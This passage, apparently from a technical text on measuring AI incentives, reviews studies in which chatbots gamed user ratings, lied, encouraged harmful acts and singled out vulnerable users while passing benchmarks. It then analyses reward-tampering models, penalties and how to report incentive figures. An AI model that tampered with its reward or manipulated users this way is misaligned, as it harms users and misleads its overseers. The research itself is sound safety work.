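A chatbot trained on its users' ratings is in much the same position as a recommender trained on clicks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained such a chatbot at Meta using feedback from real users. Users can attach a "Love" reaction, a heart, to the Meta AI chatbot's messages, and about one in a thousand messages gets one. The team trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They compared three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on the predicted reactions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

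When trained too strongly to earn hearts, the model began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a good note, so the model learned to produce more of something that accompanies hearts. This is gaming the feedback, and it isn't evidence that users' opinions or wishes changed. The experiment does show that a company can train on live reactions, that users respond, and that the model learns shortcuts its designers didn't intend.

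Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for worse shortcuts using simulated users, partly because deploying such models on real people would be hard to justify. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that a simulated user had rated good or bad. There were four settings:

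| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To lie, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse extreme views |

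The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The four settings test more than one incentive. In the therapy and politics settings, the user arrives already wanting something and the model tells them what they want to hear, which corresponds to the direct path from post to click. Only the advice setting resembles the worked example, since the user is undecided, the model changes what they do, and the change produces the good rating. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was also unrealistic. They didn't calculate a loss for it, though they could have used their simulator to hold the user's choice at what it would have been after neutral advice, rerun the rest of the conversation, and measure how far the ratings fell.

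Their result on rare users shows why an average loss can mislead. In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If manipulating such a user gained 0.8, the gain from a converted user in the worked model, the loss averaged over all users would be only 0.016. Training still produced this strategy, because treating those users differently did not reduce the reward from the other 98%. The worked model has a milder version of this problem, since its average loss of 0.04 combines a loss of 0.08 for one estimate with 0 for the other. A reported loss should therefore be broken down by what the agent can observe about the user, or at least be accompanied by the largest value.

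Blocking the bad behaviour proved difficult. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A fixed-policy calculation would have missed this change. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored no differently from the original model on those tests, which contain few conversations with the kind of person it had learned to identify.

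## Comparing designs and avoiding false rankings

Designers mostly need these measurements to choose between versions of a system. Correct measurements can still produce a misleading ranking if the versions score outcomes on different scales, or if the analysts modeled the agent or its environment differently.

### Two measures, two orders

In the one-day tampering model, the agent either works, which finishes its task 80% of the time, or tampers, which alters its reward function with probability p. If the designers add a penalty of 0.1 for choosing to tamper, then at p = 0.95 tampering is worth 0.85 and working is still worth 0.8.

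| Measure | No charge | Charge of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Value of control | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Fixed-policy loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Re-optimised loss | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The charged design is better by re-optimised loss and worse by value of control. The fixed-policy loss is 0.95 for both designs. If the original function stayed in place, a charged agent that kept tampering would get −0.1, so its loss would be 0.85 − (−0.1) = 0.95.

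The re-optimised loss is the right basis for deciding which agent gains less from the means of tampering it already has. The value of control measures how much an agent would gain from means it lacks. With full control, the agent could work, avoid the charge and still have the function altered every time, so it would get 1 in either design. The charged agent would gain 0.15 from that control, while the uncharged agent would gain only 0.05 because it already gets most of the benefit. If the next release will give the agent new tools, or if outsiders might alter the function for it, the designers should also consider the ranking by value of control.

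The rankings conflict because re-optimised loss and value of control add up to 0.2 with or without the charge, so the charge can only shift value from one to the other. Making the agent better at its ordinary work reduces the total. For example, an uncharged agent that finished its task 90% of the time would have a re-optimised loss of 0.05 and a value of control of 0.05, for a total of 0.1.

### Rankings that hold whatever p is

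A real team would not know that p is exactly 0.95, but it can rank the designs without estimating p. The re-optimised loss is the larger of 0 and p − 0.8 in the uncharged design, and the larger of 0 and p − 0.9 in the charged design. The charged design is therefore never worse by this measure, and it is strictly better whenever p is above 0.8.

If p lies between 0.85 and 1, the loss is 0.05 to 0.2 without the charge and 0 to 0.1 with it. But p has the same value in both designs, and the charged design has the lower loss at every value in the range. Reporting a separate range for each design would hide this, because the ranges overlap and could make the ranking look uncertain. It is more useful to report the difference in loss at each p, which lies between 0.05 and 0.1.

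Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a statistical version of this precaution. To compare two variants of a language model, the developers resampled the evaluation tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's two results paired, and calculated intervals from the spread of the differences. They warn that these intervals leave out other uncertainties, such as variation between training runs and systematic grading errors.

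Other pairs of designs have no such ranking. Suppose a third design charges nothing for a successful attempt and 2 for a failed one.

| p | Loss with no charge | Loss with 0.1 per attempt | Loss with 2 per failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two charges are equally effective at p = 0.95, where an attempt fails 5% of the time and the average charge for failure is 0.1. At lower p, charging for failure works at least as well, and at higher p the flat charge works better. An agent that became more skilled at tampering could therefore reverse the ranking even if neither design changed. A team choosing between them should report the crossover point along with its best estimate of p.

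### Units

Multiplying every utility by 100 leaves an optimal agent's choices unchanged, but it multiplies V*, the value of control and both losses by 100. One team might give its agent a reward of 1 for a finished task or an altered function, with no penalty for tampering, while another gives 100 and subtracts 5 for tampering. At p = 0.95, the re-optimised loss is 0.15 for the first agent and 90 − 80 = 10 for the second. Dividing each loss by the reward for a finished task gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the second agent has the weaker incentive even though its raw loss is much larger.

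Dividing the loss by V* doesn't solve the problem, because anyone could make an incentive look negligible by adding a large constant to every reward. In the original design, the loss is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16% of V*. If the designers add 10 to every reward, the agent behaves exactly as before and the loss is still 0.15, but it is now 0.15 / 10.95, or about 1.4% of V*.

A ratio of two differences in utility avoids both problems. If utility U becomes aU + b, with a positive, subtracting one expected utility from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a. However, dividing each agent's loss by its advantage from tampering rather than working gives 100% in both designs (0.15 / 0.15 and 0.05 / 0.05), because tampering raises utility only through the reward function. This ratio therefore hides the effect of the charge. A better divisor is a difference that is the same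 in both designs, such as the gap in utility between a finished and an unfinished task.

Reflection AI combined scores from different benchmarks in a similar way. For each benchmark, the developers chose a lower reference score f and an upper reference score h, and converted a raw score s to (s − f) / (h − f). They raised h as stronger models appeared, and they note that overall scores are directly comparable only when calculated with the same references.

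### Whether size matters to a perfect optimiser

A sceptic could object that ranking the designs by loss is uninformative. At p = 0.95, a perfect optimiser tampers every day in both designs, and the user's task never gets done. The penalty of 0.1 changes the figures without changing this behaviour. On this view, designers need to know only whether the re-optimised loss is above zero.

The objection is correct about what a perfect optimiser does. Even then, the designers can use the size of the loss to work out how much more penalty they need. Deterring the charged agent takes a further penalty of just over 0.05, and deterring the uncharged one takes just over 0.15.

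Size also affects behaviour when agents are imperfect. The Boltzmann policy, a common model of an imperfect agent, selects each option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser.

| β | Chance of tampering with no charge | Chance of tampering with a charge of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
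| 20 | 95% | 73% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% |

A team could estimate β from harmless choices. At β = 20, an agent picks the better of two options that differ by 0.1 in utility about 88% of the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* fits β to a mouse that heads towards cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Doubling the utilities would halve β, so an estimate of β is meaningful only with its units.

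Training gives another reason to care about size. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how any trait of a model's responses changes in one update:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for traits that depend only on the prompt and the response. It was tested on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with a user's hint attached. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the influence of wrong hints changed during training, and the formula closely tracked the change.

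We can apply the formula to tampering under an invented training rule. Suppose each update multiplies a choice's probability by 1 + 0.1 × (its expected utility − the current average). If the agent tampers with probability q, the covariance is 0.1 × q(1 − q) × (utility of tampering − utility of working), so tampering initially spreads three times as fast in the uncharged design. Starting from q = 1%, the uncharged agent tampers about 95% of the time after 500 updates, and the charged agent about 11%. Stopping training at that point would produce very different systems, even though the incentive is positive in both designs.

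With enough further updates, both agents would tamper nearly every time. A small loss may therefore give only temporary protection. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect longer reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking, because following the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. We also can't use the loss to predict what happens if the agent never tries tampering during training. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait linked to reward could not grow if none of the available responses showed it.

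In practice, developers' penalties often have partial effects of this kind. After Reflection AI trained a model on customer-service tasks, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers penalised these questions, and the model asked fewer of them.

An agent's behaviour also cannot be inferred from the size of an incentive alone. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5 strongly represented the incentives in simple games in its internal activity but only weakly reflected them in its choices. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that an incentive has no effect on an agent unless it enters the agent's decision problem. If the designers write the charge of 0.1 into a policy document but leave it out of the training reward, the calculated loss falls but the agent does not change.

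The effect of a charge also depends on when the agent learns about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends multi-agent influence diagrams to cases where each agent chooses its policy knowing about some interventions and not others, and applies this to taxes and reward schemes. Suppose a team adds a charge of 0.2 after training. The agent keeps tampering, and its utility drops from 0.95 to 0.75. Had it been trained with the charge, it would have worked instead of tampering and received 0.8. A re-optimised loss for the design with the charge describes only the agent trained with it.

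### What counts as the agent

Two analysts can also get different figures for the same machine if they define the agent differently, as in a Q-learner example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano. In the tampering model at p = 0.95, the Q-learner learns estimates of 0.95 for tampering and 0.8 for working. If the agent is the whole system, its re-optimised loss for the reward function is 0.15. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the loss is 0. A team that used the narrower definition could rank this design above the charged one, even though it tampers just as often.

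*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to settle such cases by experiment. It counts a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to adopt a different policy. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change. The definition also covers a reinforcement learning process, but generally not the frozen network it produces.

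Their procedure treats the rule for each variable as something an experimenter can change. In outline:

1. Change one variable's rule, keep the other variables' rules fixed, and let the system adapt. Record which rules change in response.
2. Label a variable as a decision if its rule adapts in this way but stops adapting when the variable no longer affects anything.
3. Label a variable as a utility if the decision still adapts to its rule after everything downstream of that variable has stopped responding to it.

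In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese moves to the left, the mouse learns to go left. It also adapts if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves, but only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Cheese is therefore the utility, and position is only a means to it.

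To run the experiment on the Q-learner, the analyst would lower p to 0.5 and train it again. Its estimate for tampering would fall to 0.5, and it would work instead. The system and its training together respond to how the reward function can be influenced, so the analyst should draw the agent to include both and report 0.15.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their reward. Modelling only the critic as an agent makes the incentive to influence the state disappear. Their procedure instead finds two agents, so the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't apply. A coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward has one agent, and the incentive reappears.

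The same test reveals a false ranking in the recommender example. If the designers reward predicted clicks, no arrow runs from users' influenced opinions to the prediction, so the loss for opinions falls from 0.04 to 0. Yet a recommender whose predictor learned from past records keeps showing emotive posts. If emotive posts stopped changing minds and the designers retrained the predictor, the recommender would lose its reason to prefer those posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no rule, except those for decisions, depends on another variable's rule. This example fails that condition because the rule for predicted clicks depends on the rule for opinions.

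The method is guaranteed to produce a correct diagram only if the agents respond optimally to every change and the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. For a large model, each change could require a new training run, so the method is most practical in simulations. It can also wrongly classify a human and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent.

The labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's causes as utilities. For example, leaving recorded reward out of the tampering diagram would make an altered function look like something the agent wants for its own sake.

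Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. In their view, calling something an agent requires choosing its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't include a formal proof. Even if it is right, designs can still be compared if the analyst makes the same choices for every design.

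Observing a system's behavior is no substitute for making these choices. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that outside constraints can keep a system from doing what it otherwise could. An agent locked out of its reward function never tampers with it, so its record looks the same as that of an agent with no interest in tampering.

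### Splitting and merging variables

Splitting one variable into two can change the figures even when the system stays the same. Suppose tampering rewrites a configuration file, and the program then loads the function from that file. If the diagram has separate nodes for the file and the loaded function, each has a re-optimised loss of 0.15, because holding either at its normal state defeats the tampering. Adding the two losses gives 0.30, twice the true gain.

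A detailed diagram can also make a design look safer than an identical one drawn with less detail. If tampering alters two copies of the function at once, and either copy is enough to produce the reward, each copy has a loss of 0. A diagram with one node for the function in force would give 0.15. Calculating the loss for both copies together also gives 0.15.

Merging variables can make the measured loss include wanted influence as well as unwanted influence. The charity's agent had a re-optimised loss of 3 dollars for the donor's mood. If the analyst merges the mood with the donor's reading of the letter into one node, "reaction to the letter", every path from the decision to the donation runs through that node. The loss for the merged node is then 6 dollars, the agent's whole advantage over the newsletter.

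van Merwijk and colleagues give conditions under which merging nodes preserves a positive value of information. For instance, each decision must have the same information before and after the merger, and only linked decisions may be merged. The charity example shows that the size of a loss has no such protection, so the analyst should draw competing designs at the same level of detail.

Kenton and colleagues also advise that each variable should represent something the analyst cares about, and that it should be clear how to measure it and how to set it. Its values should cover every case without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. A diagram with separate nodes for "function altered" and "function original" would break this last rule, because nobody could hold one fixed while changing the other.

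### Several decisions

Carey's combination lock opens only if both digits are 9, so influence over the second digit is valuable only to an agent that sets the first digit to 9. To handle such cases, Carey defines four versions of an incentive at a given decision, which differ in the policies the analyst considers for the remaining decisions.

| Version | The incentive is present under | Present for the second digit? |
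|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | Every policy | No |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy | Yes |

Each version implies the ones below it. Changing the lock shows further differences between them. If the lock also opened whenever the first digit was 0, an optimal agent could use either method. Only an agent that enters two 9s would have an incentive to control the second digit, so the incentive would be E-optimal but not A-optimal. If the shortcut also gave twice the reward, every optimal agent would take it. The incentive would then be only E-pre-optimal, but a badly trained agent that had not found the shortcut could still have that incentive.

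We should expect A-optimal incentives in any fully trained system. A guarantee that also covers partly trained systems requires ruling out the E-pre-optimal version. The graph is sometimes enough to rule it out, because Carey proves that an analyst can treat all the other decisions as ordinary variables and apply the single-decision test. If that test rules the incentive out, none of the four versions is present.

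To report an amount, the analyst has to fix a policy for the other decisions or give a range, which is 0 to 1 for the second digit. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates a definition by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch that helps to identify which other policies matter. Decision A strategically relies on decision B if changing only the policy at B can make a previously optimal rule at A stop being optimal. Setting the second digit to 0 is as good as any other choice when the first digit is 8, but not when it is 9, so the second decision relies on the first. A comparison of two locks would be unfair if the analyst assumed that a trained agent sets the first digit of one and an untrained agent sets the first digit of the other.

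### A checklist for reporting a figure

A reader can check a figure or compare it with another only if the analyst reports the measure used and the items below. The right-hand column gives these items for the re-optimised loss of 0.05 in the charged design.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What counts as the agent, the variables and arrows, the source of the functions, and any assumptions about counterfactuals that experiments can't test | The whole system including its training; the one-day tampering diagram; invented functions |
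| Reference decision | The decision that supplies the comparison, and why | Work, because it is the intended behaviour |
| Units | What one unit of utility is worth, and over what period | The reward for one finished task, per day |
| Policy assumption | Whether the policy is optimal or trained, what the agent knew when it was chosen, whether it may adapt, and the policy at any other decisions | Optimal; chosen with the charge in place; free to adapt; no other decisions |
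| Range of parameters | The plausible values, the resulting figures, and where any ranking reverses | For p from 0.85 to 1, a loss of 0 to 0.1, always below the loss without the charge |
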